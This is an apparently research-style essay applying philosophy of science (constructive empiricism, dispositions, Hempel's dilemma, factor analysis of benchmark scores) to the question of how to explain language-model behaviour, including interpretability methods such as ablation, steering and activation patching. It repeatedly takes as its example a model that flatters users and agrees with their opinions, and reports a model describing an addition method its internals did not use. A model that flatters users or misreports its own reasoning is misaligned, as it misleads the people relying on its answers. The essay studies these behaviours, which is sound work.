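Scientific realists use the argument to defend belief in things nobody can observe. Bas van Fraassen rejected this use in *The Scientific Image* (1980), where he proposed constructive empiricism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* (2008) quotes him as saying that science aims at empirically adequate theories, and that accepting a theory involves believing only that it is empirically adequate. A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things is true. Someone can therefore accept the atomic theory and work with it without believing in atoms.

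Chibeni (2008), in *Explanations in Microphysics*, quotes the main steps of van Fraassen's reply to the argument from coincidence, which come to this:

1. The argument supports realism only if every regularity in nature needs an explanation.
2. That demand cannot be met.
3. So the argument does not support realism.

Van Fraassen gives two reasons why the demand to explain every regularity cannot be met. The first is that a law that explains a regularity is itself a regularity, so it would need a further law to explain it, and so on without end. We eventually have to accept some regularity as a brute fact, and he sees no reason why it shouldn't be one we can observe. The second reason comes from quantum mechanics, in which measurements on widely separated particles give correlated results. Experiments have ruled out explaining these correlations by hidden properties that the particles carry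 from their common source and that act only locally.

Van Fraassen rejects the premise that a correlation without a cause would be a coincidence. For him, calling an event a coincidence doesn't mean it has no causes. His example in *The Scientific Image* is two friends who meet at the market. Each has a reason for being there, and the two reasons together explain the meeting, but it is a coincidence because neither went there to meet the other.

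He still allows that looking for common causes is a useful "tactical maxim" for building theories. He also tells Perrin's story differently, arguing that the atomic theory's difficulty in the nineteenth century was that it contained quantities that no measurement could fix, or that different measurements fixed inconsistently. In the 1820s, Jean-Baptiste Dumas measured the densities of mercury and sulphur vapour and could not get consistent atomic weights from them. Physicists who treated gas molecules as smooth, rigid spheres derived a ratio of about 1.67 between two specific heats of a gas, but experiments gave 1.4. On this account, Perrin completed a long effort to tie every important quantity in the theory to measurements and to make the measurements agree, an empirical success that physicists could welcome whatever they believed about unobservable things.

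Chibeni replies for the realists that their argument doesn't require every regularity to have an explanation. He says that apparently no realist has ever demanded an explanation for everything, and that a theory can explain something even if nobody can explain the theory's own laws. He also thinks van Fraassen misread J. J. C. Smart, who had warned of "cosmic coincidences". Smart argued that if a theory about unobservable things already predicts a wide range of phenomena correctly, its success would be a coincidence unless the theory were roughly true. This argument doesn't apply to regularities for which no theory exists. Chibeni also points out that David Bohm explained the quantum correlations in 1952 with hidden variables that act non-locally, though many physicists won't accept what this requires. Many other phenomena have explanations even if these correlations don't.

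Realists can therefore keep both premises of the argument from coincidence for cases like Perrin's, where a specific theory accounts for a specific agreement. That seems a good answer to the regress, but it does not answer another of van Fraassen's objections, which *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997) calls the argument of the bad lot. Even if the best possible explanation were always true, people can choose only among the explanations they have thought of, and the true one may not be among them.

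This objection is serious for the model that agrees with its users. The model may be treating the user's opinion as evidence about the right answer, or it may be continuing the conversation as conversations between like-minded people usually go in its training data, or there may be an explanation that nobody has proposed. An observer who decides that the model is a flatterer because no other explanation comes to mind could therefore be wrong.

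The dispute about unobservable things matters much less for models than for atoms, because researchers can record a network's weights and activations instead of inferring that they exist. A follower of van Fraassen can accept that a direction exists in the activations and still doubt that it produces agreement on every subject, which is a question for experiments. The model's agreement is also not a brute fact, since a computation produces it. Van Fraassen's position is still useful in practice for a company that only needs to know how often its chatbot agrees with users. The company can measure that without studying the model's internals, although it then has to judge how far the measured rate will hold in new conditions.

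### Must a disposition have a causal basis?

A model's tendency to agree with users is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it, and the model has its tendency even while nobody is using it. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982) argue in *Three theses about dispositions* that every disposition must have a causal basis, including irreducibly probabilistic ones. The basis is the property that produces the response when the trigger occurs, such as the bonding that makes a glass shatter when struck. This is easy to support in everyday cases. If two glasses receive exactly the same blow, chance plays no part and only one breaks, something about the glasses must differ.

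Prior and her colleagues also hold that a disposition is distinct from its basis and has no causal power of its own. A window and a biscuit are both fragile although their structures have little in common, so fragility can't be either structure. And if the blow and the bonding in the glass are together enough to break the window, its fragility isn't a further cause of the breaking.

Other philosophers think that some dispositions could be bare, with no further basis. Bauer's *Four Theories of Pure Dispositions* lists five who accept this possibility or something close to it. The usual example is an electron's charge, which is a tendency to repel other electrons. Physicists have found no parts or inner structure in an electron that could be the basis of this tendency. Hoffman's *Must Dispositions Have a Basis?* defends the opposite view, that an object with a disposition must have it because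 of some intrinsic characteristic. Hoffman replies to two objections from J. L. Mackie: that two objects could be alike internally and still have different dispositions, and that objects might act on each other at a distance.

Whoever is right about electrons, a network's dispositions aren't bare, because its weights and computation supply a basis for all of them. That basis includes the rule for picking tokens. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "Yes", the agreeing answer to some question. It will agree every time in a program that always takes the most probable token, but in only about 60% of runs in a program that samples. So two copies of the same weights can have different dispositions. This is consistent with the view of Prior and her colleagues, since the difference lies in the surrounding program.

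However, a basis need not be a single thing. One program might return whatever opinion the user has stated, while another looks up its answer in a table of 400 entries, one for each pairing of the 200 questions with the two possible opinions. If every entry matches the user's opinion, both programs agree with the user on all 200 questions. Changing the first program's rule can alter every answer, while changing one table entry alters only one. The two programs have the same disposition on these questions, so we can't tell from their answers which basis each one has.

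The basis also doesn't have to be compact. Suppose that a model agrees with users on some of the 200 questions but not on others. There are 2²⁰⁰ possible patterns of agreement but fewer than 2¹⁹⁰ descriptions of under 190 binary digits, so fewer than one pattern in 1,000 has a description that short. Training doesn't pick patterns at random, and the patterns in real models may be far more orderly than most of these, but the existence of a basis doesn't guarantee that, so it has to be investigated. Even a compact basis may be hard to describe in words. For example, agreement could depend on one weighted sum of thousands of activations that corresponds to no concept people have.

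Sometimes a set of dispositions does have one simple basis. According to *Atoms*, metals conduct electricity well because some of their electrons can move freely from atom to atom. Perrin adds that these electrons explain why metals are opaque and shiny and conduct heat. Physicists needed a theory of electrons, supported by measurements, to discover this. They could not have inferred it from the general claim that conductivity must have some basis.

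### The theoretician's dilemma

Even if a hidden quantity exists, it might be superfluous in a theory. In "The Theoretician's Dilemma" (1958), the philosopher Carl Hempel considered this argument about theoretical terms, meaning words for things that nobody observes directly:

1. Theoretical terms either establish connections between observable things or they don't.
2. If they don't, they are unnecessary.
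3. If they do, a law could state those connections directly, so they are still unnecessary.
4. So theoretical terms are unnecessary.

Craig's theorem, which the logician William Craig published in 1953, seems to show that the direct law is always available. Suppose a computer can list all the consequences of a theory and recognise the ones that contain only observational words, B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on. The axioms of the replacement theory are then B₁, "B₂ and B₂", "B₃ and B₃ and B₃", and so on, with the nth sentence repeated n times. The repetition lets a computer check whether any given sentence is an axiom by counting the repetitions, running the original list to that position and comparing the sentence it finds there with the repeated one. The new theory has the same observational consequences as the old one and contains no theoretical terms. But it usually has infinitely many axioms, and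 the only general way to produce them is to work them out from the old theory.

Perrin noticed a simpler way to remove Avogadro's number. Van Fraassen quotes a passage in which he takes two laws that each express N in terms of measurable quantities:

$$N = f(a, a', a'', \ldots) \qquad N = g(b, b', b'', \ldots)$$

It follows that f(a, a′, a″, …) = g(b, b′, b″, …), which connects, for example, Brownian motion with the decay of radium without mentioning N. Opponents of hidden entities could take this as support. Railton (1989) describes their charge that such entities explain nothing, because they yield no predictions beyond those of the purely observational version of a theory. But removing N makes the account somewhat less orderly. Thirteen formulas for N become 78 equations between pairs of procedures, of which 12 are enough to imply the rest, and those equations don't explain why all thirteen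 procedures are connected.

Hempel himself rejected the dilemma's step from "theoretical terms connect observations" to "theoretical terms are unnecessary". He argued that theories are for making probable inferences as well as strict deductions, and that a replacement built by Craig's method can lose the probable ones. His example treats "white phosphorus" as a theoretical term in a theory containing only the claims that white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, burns the skin and ignites at 30°C. Nothing observational follows strictly from this theory, because it doesn't include the claim that everything with a garlic smell is phosphorus, so the replacement theory is empty. Yet someone who finds a substance with the first three properties can reasonably infer that it is probably white phosphorus, and therefore that it will probably ignite at 30°C.

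The same choice comes up when a researcher tests many models and finds that those that agree with users' opinions also praise users' bad essays and give up correct answers when users object. "Strength of the tendency to please" could be a theoretical term that connects the three tests and helps predict the result of a fourth. Hempel's answer gives only modest support for keeping the term, because a statistician could also predict that result directly from the correlations between similar tests.

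A claim about a particular direction in the activations is more useful than that, because it implies that agreement will become rarer if a researcher weakens the direction while the model runs. The correlations between test scores do not imply this. Once researchers can record and change the direction, it is no longer hidden in Hempel's sense, so the dilemma gives them no reason to remove it from the theory.

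### Effects are things to explain

A law that connects opinions to answers might be enough for prediction, but the philosopher Robert Cummins denies that such a law explains anything. In "'How Does It Work?' versus 'What Are the Laws?'" (2000), he points out that psychologists usually call their regularities "effects". In the McGurk effect, people who hear the sound "ba" while watching a mouth pronounce "ga" often report hearing "da". Citing the McGurk effect doesn't explain why a particular listener heard "da", because hearing "da" under those conditions is the effect. Cummins concludes that psychological regularities themselves need explaining, and that the explanation has to show how the system works.

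Salmon takes a similar view of physics. Long before Newton, sailors knew how the tides varied with the position and phase of the moon, but they rightly thought that they did not understand the tides. Salmon also shows that a law can let us infer one fact from another that doesn't explain it. Anyone can calculate how much air somebody pumped into an air mattress from its pressure, temperature and volume, but the present pressure doesn't explain why that person pumped in so much. In the invented test, a reader who sees only a pair of changed answers can usually tell which opinion the user stated in each conversation, although the answers don't explain the opinions.

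"It agreed about taxes because it agrees with users about everything" is therefore a poor explanation of how the model came to agree about taxes. But Cummins may be a little too strict here. Although the sentence doesn't identify a cause, it narrows the search for one by indicating that the answer had little to do with taxes in particular, so an investigator needn't start by looking for a special bias on that subject.

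The details of an effect can narrow the search further. Cummins compares two machines that multiply correctly. One uses the method taught in school, and the other adds a number to itself repeatedly. The second machine takes about twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12, while the first does not. This difference in timing doesn't explain either machine's answers, but it is evidence about how each one gets them. For a model that agrees with its users, a tester could vary how confidently the user states an opinion, or attribute the opinion to a third person. If the model agrees with the third person just as often, a special tendency to please the user becomes a less likely explanation.

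## Patterns that do not come from one shared mechanism

A model that sides with its users on 150 questions may have one part that produces all of that agreement. It may also have learned to agree on each question separately, or its training may have rewarded agreement on every subject without favouring any particular way of producing it. The scoring method could also have created some of the pattern. Researchers can often identify the causes by changing one thing at a time, such as a part of the model, the training data or the scoring, and measuring how much the pattern changes.

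### A machine that stores every answer

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that converses sensibly without any general method for doing so. Its programmers start with every exchange that people could type in an hour, a huge but finite number, and keep those in which all of one side's remarks make sense as replies. To make these remarks convincing, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would have typed. When an interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the stored exchanges that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. If the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds an exchange that begins with A, B and C and prints its fourth sentence.

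Block thinks that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. He allows that more than one kind of processing would qualify, since Martians with psychological mechanisms quite different from ours could still be intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, counts against it.

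Whether or not the machine is intelligent, it is like the earlier program that agreed with users by looking up each answer in a table. All the machine's replies sound like Aunt Bertha, but no part of it smaller than the whole list produces that style.

Breaking the search routine would stop the machine from replying at all. But the routine would work just as well on a list written in somebody else's style, so it doesn't explain why the replies sound like Aunt Bertha. Language models have parts like this too. For example, damaging the final matrix that produces the token scores would end a model's flattery along with everything else it does. A good candidate for the cause of a pattern should therefore be something researchers can change to remove the pattern while the model keeps working.

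No trained model could be a complete table of this kind. If an interrogator made 20 remarks, each chosen from only 1,000 possibilities, the table would need 10⁶⁰ branches, while the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. A model with a few billion weights has to use the same parts for many inputs. But it may still have hundreds of parts that each cover some of the inputs, and no single part that covers them all.

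### Arithmetic from many partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found something like this in arithmetic. They studied how four models complete prompts such as "226 - 68 =", focusing mainly on Meta's Llama3-8B, which reads any whole number up to 1,000 as one token. They used activation patching to find which components mattered. While the model processed one prompt, they replaced one component's activations with those from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the probabilities shifted towards the other prompt's answer. They found that a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, where feed-forward blocks in the second half of the network raised the score of the right answer. When they replaced the activations of all other components with averages, the model kept 96% of its performance,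 measured by the score it gave to the correct answer.

In each layer, about 200 neurons, or roughly 1.5%, were enough for the model to answer arithmetic problems correctly. A neuron here is a single activation inside a feed-forward block. One of these neurons responds strongly to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when it falls within a certain range. Many such rules apply to "226 - 68". Each adds a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the most probable answer. An automated procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule.

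When the experimenters set all the neurons for one rule to zero, accuracy on prompts that fit the rule fell by an average of 29%, from 95%. It fell less, on average, on prompts that did not fit the rule. If one procedure did all the sums, disabling it should have ruined them all. Disabling neurons from several rules that applied to the same prompt did much more damage than disabling an equal number from rules that did not apply to it.

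This is good evidence that the model's success at arithmetic has many partial causes. The weakest part of this evidence is the list of rules, which the experimenters made by looking for patterns people would recognise. They found no clear pattern in the neurons the procedure could not match. They also acknowledge that models that read numbers digit by digit might work differently.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with another method. *Circuit Tracing* describes how they build a replacement model by swapping the feed-forward blocks for a more interpretable component trained to imitate them. The units of this component are called features, and the researchers can graph how they affect one another on a given prompt. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the sum at about 92. Another deals only with the last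 digits, where a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got this answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which doesn't match the graph.

The feature for 6 and 9 is itself a shared cause, because it was active in many texts that contain no explicit sum. In citations of the journal *Polymer*, for example, it helped the model predict the year of volume 36, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements and in a column of rising costs. So the model's tendency to write a 5 in these different places seems to have one internal cause, even though its general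 success at addition does not.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) gives a rival account of addition. Some earlier researchers had modelled numbers inside a language model as points on a circle. Adding then means turning through an angle, as when a clock hand at 9 moves 5 hours and points to 2, and one rule for turning would cover every sum. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features for addition, but consider them only part of a more complex mechanism.

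### Causes in the training

Some networks learn a single procedure for addition. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small network to add whole numbers, verified the whole algorithm it had learned, including rare cases, and reused its circuits for subtraction. Llama3-8B also adds well, but it uses a collection of imperfect rules. Training rewarded both networks for correct sums, and this can produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. Aunt Bertha's style also has a common cause outside the program, since the programmers had her in mind when they wrote each reply.

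Nikankin and colleagues also tracked how the rules developed during training. They examined saved versions of another model, Pythia-6.9B, at intervals from step 23,000, when it first did arithmetic well, to step 143,000, when training ended. The final set of rules built up gradually. In the earlier versions, the rules that survived to the end already accounted for an average of 79% of what all the rules contributed. They found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism for arithmetic.

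A developer can test whether a pattern comes from the data by changing the data. Suppose a model agrees with its users about everything, and the developer retrains it without any conversations in which an assistant agrees with somebody about politics. If the model learned the habit separately for each subject, it should stop agreeing about politics but continue to agree about everything else. If it still agrees about politics, it must have carried the habit over from other subjects, which is evidence that some part of the model handles several subjects at once. The developer could also train several copies from different random starting weights. If all the copies agree with users but rely on different parts to do so, the data explain the habit they share.

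### Causes in the measurement

Sometimes a pattern comes from the test rather than the model. Suppose an automated judge grades 100 models separately on their medical and legal answers, and the quality of a model's medical answers is unrelated to the quality of its legal ones. But some models write long answers on every subject, and the judge gives extra marks for length. If these extra marks vary between models as much as quality does, and independently of it, length accounts for half of the variance in each set of grades, so the two sets correlate at 0.5. Someone who trusted the judge would wrongly conclude that models that are better at medicine also tend to be better at law.

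Researchers can check for this by having people regrade a sample of the same answers, or by comparing only answers of similar length. The correlation should shrink if it comes from the judge's bias and persist if it comes from the models. The worry is realistic, because in *An Emergent Mirage* a difference in response length accounted for most of an apparent improvement in a misaligned model.

Test scores can also correlate because the tests overlap in content. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) fitted one general factor to scores on several benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). Scores on MMLU, a large test of academic knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, were more strongly correlated than the general factor predicted, because MMLU also contains science and maths questions. Removing those questions and recalculating the correlation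 would test this explanation.

### How factor analysis extracts a general factor

Benchmark scores are the best-studied case of a pattern that seems to come from one hidden ability. Models that do well at programming also tend to do well at mathematics, general knowledge and reading. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people's scores on cognitive tests and proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence or g, caused it. Psychologists call this pattern, in which every pair of tests is positively correlated, the positive manifold.

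In its simplest form, factor analysis treats each score as a mixture of one hidden quantity and something specific to the test:

$$z_j = \lambda_j\, g + e_j$$

Here $z_j$ is a model's score on test j, rescaled so that all tests have the same mean and a variance of 1. The hidden quantity is g, and $e_j$ is the part of the score that no other test shares. The loading $\lambda_j$ measures how strongly the test depends on g. The correlation between two tests should then equal the product of their loadings. If three tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their correlations are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. The analysis estimates the loadings from the correlations, and the average squared loading is the share of the total variance that g explains.

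Only the factor connects the tests, so it screens them off from one another, as Reichenbach required of a common cause. With three tests, three loadings can usually fit the three correlations exactly, so the fit is a weak test of this idea. Four tests have six correlations but only four loadings, so a single factor can fail to fit. For instance, the correlation between tests 1 and 2 multiplied by that between 3 and 4 must equal the correlation between 1 and 3 multiplied by that between 2 and 4. When real scores break such rules, researchers add factors. To decide how many, they often compare the data with shuffled data, in which any apparent factor is due to chance.

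### What studies of language models have found

The largest of these studies is *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024). Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public website, but many were near-copies of one another, and counting these separately would overstate the evidence. They removed models with similar scores, similar names and the same number of parameters, which left 591. Larger samples with less strict filtering gave very similar results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the average loading on Ilić and Gignac's general factor was 0.81, which is consistent with the factor's 65.6% share of the variance, since 0.81² is about 0.656.

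Other studies have used different models and tests. The earliest, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor and pointed out that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Krakauer (2026) asked in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* whether the factor had changed as models improved.

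| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* | 29 | 27 | Three factors; average correlation 0.56 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor with 65.6% of the variance, plus a smaller one for knowledge and reading; average correlation 0.73 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% of the variance |
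| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First principal component with 90% of the variance |

In people, the general factor usually explains 40 to 50% of the variance. Krakauer's 90% is for a principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. It isn't directly comparable with the other figures because it includes variance specific to single tests. If five tests all correlate at 0.5 with each other, the first principal component explains 60% of the variance, but a common factor explains only 50%. The number of factors is also less settled than it appears in the table. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* mentions that Ruan and colleagues (2024) needed several components to describe the performance of language models.

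Some of Krakauer's 90% arises because scores rise together over time. With a linear trend removed from each test, the first component still explained 77% of the variance, so release date can't be the whole explanation.

Krakauer also argues that models have begun to specialise. On a set of four tests, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models released after September 2024. Krakauer concedes that four models are too few to confirm this. Four models with unrelated scores on four tests would give a first component of about 60% on average, so 64% is very little evidence of how strong the general factor is.

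After removing the first component from the five-test data, Krakauer found that the remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and took this as a sign that specialised abilities lie beneath the general one. But an average close to this is almost guaranteed. When five tests contribute about equally to a component, removing it leaves each model with five scores that add up to nearly zero, and five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. The pairs that remained positive are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with PhD-level science (0.59), and school maths problems correlated with programming (0.53), so some tests seem to share something that the others lack.

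All these results describe differences between models. A general factor across 591 models doesn't imply that any of them contains a part responsible for all its scores. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters tend to score higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns. Size may well be a common cause of the scores, but it is a property of the whole network. To find out what the factor implies about a model's internals, we need to compare possible explanations for it.

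### One ability, or abilities that help one another

On the most direct reading, models differ in one underlying ability that every test measures to some degree. Ilić and Gignac suggest that the models may share "a common underlying efficiency in processing information and solving problems". They leave open whether the scores reflect intelligence or only achievement, which in people is what someone has learned from schooling and practice.

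A second possibility comes from research on people. van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, showed that a general factor can appear when separate abilities help one another to grow. They compare this to lakes. Some lakes might do better than others on every measure, from water quality to the number of species, but ecologists would not have to assume a single "lake factor", because the plants and animals in a lake affect one another. In their model of a developing mind, each ability $x_i$ grows at speed $a_i$ towards its own limit $K_i$, and the other abilities raise that limit:

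$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + \frac{a_i x_i}{K_i}\sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j$$

The number $M_{ij}$ is how much ability j helps ability i. Growth stops when $x_i$ equals $K_i$ plus the help from the other abilities. In their main simulation, 1,000 imaginary people had 16 abilities each. The limits were random and independent of one another, with an average of 3, and every $M_{ij}$ was 0.05. Solving the equations for the point at which growth stops gives

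$$x_i = \frac{K_i + 0.2\,(K_1 + K_2 + \cdots + K_{16})}{1.05}$$

The average ability therefore grows to 12 instead of 3. Each person's abilities all contain the same sum of 16 limits, so they correlate with one another at 1.04/2.04, or about 0.51. The simulated correlations were close to 0.5, and one general factor fitted the scores well. When van der Maas and colleagues set the help to zero, the correlations disappeared. When they kept the help at zero but gave the limits a correlation of 0.5, the results looked almost the same as in the main simulation, although this time the abilities depended on something shared.

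The sum in the equation is not a single ability, as g is supposed to be. Two people can have equally high sums because one has a high limit for memory and the other a high limit for language. Van der Maas and colleagues note that this version of their model is statistically equivalent to a factor model with equal loadings. So we could never distinguish the two models by sampling more adults whose abilities have finished developing, or more language models that have finished training.

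A language model's skills could plausibly help one another in this way, since a model that has learned to follow long sentences should learn more from a mathematics textbook. If they do, the correlations between skills should start weak and strengthen during training, as they do in the simulation.

### Thomson's overlapping samples

Godfrey Thomson proposed another explanation in 1916, in which the tests overlap and the abilities have no effect on one another. Suppose that there are 100 independent abilities, each with the same variance v, and that every test score is the sum of 50 abilities picked at random. The variance of a score is then 50v. Half of the abilities in one test will on average also be in another, so two tests share about 25 abilities and have a covariance of 25v. Their expected correlation is

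$$r = \frac{25v}{\sqrt{50v \times 50v}} = 0.5$$

Two tests nearly always share between 18 and 32 abilities, so almost all the correlations fall between 0.36 and 0.64. Every pair of tests is positively correlated although there is no general ability. With ten such tests, the first component would explain about 55% of the variance. A factor analysis would give loadings of about 0.71. Each test also correlates at about 0.71 with a person's total across all 100 abilities, so the general factor is in effect an estimate of that total.

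Tests that each use a fraction p of the abilities have an expected correlation of p. To reproduce Ilić and Gignac's average correlation of 0.73, each test would have to use 73 of the 100 abilities. Such a large share may not be absurd for language models, since nearly every benchmark requires a model to read English, follow instructions and give its answer in the right format.

According to van der Maas and colleagues, psychologists have raised three objections to Thomson's theory as an account of human intelligence. First, some very narrow tests load highly on g, although they should use few abilities. Second, some tests that seem unrelated correlate highly, while more similar ones, such as repeating digits forwards and backwards, correlate only modestly. Third, brain damage sometimes harms one specific ability, whereas the theory predicts that it will affect many tests. The objection about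 narrow tests may also apply to language models, because in Krakauer's data, school maths problems load on the first component about as highly as MMLU, which covers dozens of subjects. However, a maths word problem may need more abilities than its narrow subject suggests.

### How to tell the three readings apart

Experiments on a single model can distinguish these readings even when the scores alone cannot. Suppose researchers weaken small parts of a trained model one at a time and rerun ten benchmarks after each change. If one internal ability produces all the scores, weakening the part responsible for it should lower all ten, and those with the highest loadings should fall the most. If the model works as in Thomson's example, weakening any one part should slightly lower about five scores, with a different five for each part.

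Under mutual help, the effect of an intervention depends on when researchers make it. If arithmetic helped the model learn other skills, weakening it after training should harm only the tests that use arithmetic, because the other skills have already formed. But removing arithmetic from the training data at the start should make the model worse at many tests, including some without numbers. Neither of the other readings predicts this difference.

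The neurons that Nikankin and colleagues studied are a small example of what Thomson described. For each of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, about 45% of the important neurons were important for that operation alone, and the rest also served at least one other. If the quality of such parts varied independently from one model to another, skill at the four operations would still be correlated across models, even though no part was responsible for arithmetic as a whole. It is not yet known whether tests as different as programming and general knowledge share parts in the same way.

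## How interpretability research tests for a shared internal cause

To find out whether programming and general knowledge share parts inside a model, researchers would have to change a part and see whether both skills suffer. Such experiments depend on what we mean by "mechanism" and "cause", which philosophers of science have worked out in some detail.

### Mechanisms and interventions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) minimally defines a mechanism as organised parts that together bring about some phenomenon. Many philosophers accept this definition, and it matches the one used so far. In the greenhouse effect, for example, sunlight passes through the atmosphere and warms the Earth, the Earth gives off infrared radiation, and gases such as carbon dioxide absorb it. Heat builds up because of how these parts interact, and none of them would trap it alone.

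The parts of a mechanism can be spread across a model. Researchers often start by looking for a localised part, but they sometimes have to give up the assumption that parts are localised, so a direction in the model's activation space can also count as a part. A mechanism may explain a correlation, but the correlation is not itself a mechanism.

Many philosophers use Woodward's account of causation to decide whether one thing makes a difference to another. According to Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, its main condition is that X directly causes Y if changing X from outside, with everything else in the system held constant, would change Y or the probabilities of its values. A falling barometer reading predicts a storm but doesn't cause it, because moving the needle wouldn't start a storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation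 and Manipulability* says that theories of this kind treat causes as "handles or devices for manipulating effects".

Researchers can run a language model twice on the same prompt with the same random draws, change one activation in the second run, and compare the results. For language models, this greatly weakens critics' objection that it can be hard to establish what would have happened under a change nobody made.

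### What "mechanistic" means in interpretability

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that meet four conditions:

- They are model-level, meaning that they concern the network and not the surrounding program that samples tokens or uses tools.
- They are ontic, meaning that they refer to things that really exist in the network.
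- They are causal-mechanistic, meaning that they follow an unbroken chain of steps from cause to effect.
- They are falsifiable, meaning that they make predictions an experiment could contradict.

A formula that predicts a model's flattery from its score on another benchmark would fail the causal condition, however accurate it was.

Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses of the term "mechanistic interpretability". In the narrow technical sense, it covers only research that discovers causal mechanisms among a model's internal representations, and some researchers also require a complete path from input to output. In the broad technical sense, it covers any study of a model's weights or activations. A third use refers to the work of one research community, which grew up around AI safety and the ideas of Chris Olah, who coined the term. The fourth refers to interpretability research in general.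 Saphra and Wiegreffe also note that recent work under this name rarely mentions causality. A paper on the "mechanism" of flattery may therefore report only that certain activations correlate with flattery.

### What each method can show

Researchers study a model's internals with several methods, which support claims of different strengths. Suppose they suspect that one direction in a layer's activations makes a model flatter its users.

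The weakest evidence comes from probing. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations, such as whether the model is about to flatter someone. If it predicts well, the activations contain information about that property, but the model may not use this information. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't mean the pond represents it. A probe can also succeed for reasons largely unrelated to what the model has learned. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, badly designed probes appeared to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones.

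Removing a component tests whether the model uses it. In early work on neural networks, researchers disabled units at random and found that performance usually declined gradually. More recent experiments target particular neurons, attention heads or directions. To remove a direction $d$ of length 1 from a layer's activations $h$, researchers subtract the part of $h$ that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot d)\,d$$

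If $h$ has only two activations, $(5, 5)$, and $d = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $h\cdot d$ is 7, and subtracting $7d$ from $h$ leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$. This changes both activations but sets neither to zero. If the model then flatters less often, the direction contributes to flattery.

One direction may not contain all the relevant information, so Ravfogel and colleagues developed a method that repeats the procedure. To remove grammatical number, for example, they train a probe to distinguish singular from plural words, remove the direction it uses, and train another probe on what remains. If the model then makes more mistakes, it was probably using the information they removed.

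Removing part of a model to test what it does can mislead, because individual neurons often carry information about several things, and removing one may damage unrelated abilities. If nothing changes, another part may have taken over. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a criterion called completeness that can detect such backups. Researchers remove the same parts from a proposed circuit and from the whole model, then compare the results. If the circuit fails but the whole model still works, the circuit is missing a part.

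Steering changes a model in the opposite way, by adding to a direction while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the model's activations are pushed along the direction. If the model then starts to flatter people, the direction can produce flattery. Ravfogel and colleagues used a related method on the language model BERT, changing its activations so that they falsely represented a word as inside or outside a relative clause. In "The author that the critics admire ___ tired", the right verb is "is". If BERT uses clause boundaries as English grammar requires, making it treat the gap as part of the clause should cause more agreement errors, such as choosing "are" to match "critics". Such errors are stronger evidence that BERT uses clause boundaries than a general decline in its performance, because grammar predicts which mistakes should appear.

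However, a large $\alpha$ can produce a behaviour through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. If $h\cdot d$ usually lies between 0 and 3 but producing flattery takes an $\alpha$ of 30, the experiment is weak evidence about why the model flatters people in ordinary use.

Activation patching, which Nikankin and colleagues used to study arithmetic, reduces this problem because the inserted activations come from a real run. In Millière and Buckner's example, researchers take one component's activations from a run on "The capital of France is", insert them into a run on "The capital of Germany is", and measure how much the probability of "Paris" rises. A large rise is evidence that the component carries information that helps determine which city the model names. But patching can reveal only components whose activations differ between the two runs. A component that detects that the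 prompt is about a capital may have the same activations in both, so swapping them would change nothing. To find it, researchers could replace one prompt with "The currency of France is".

### A worked example of causal abstraction

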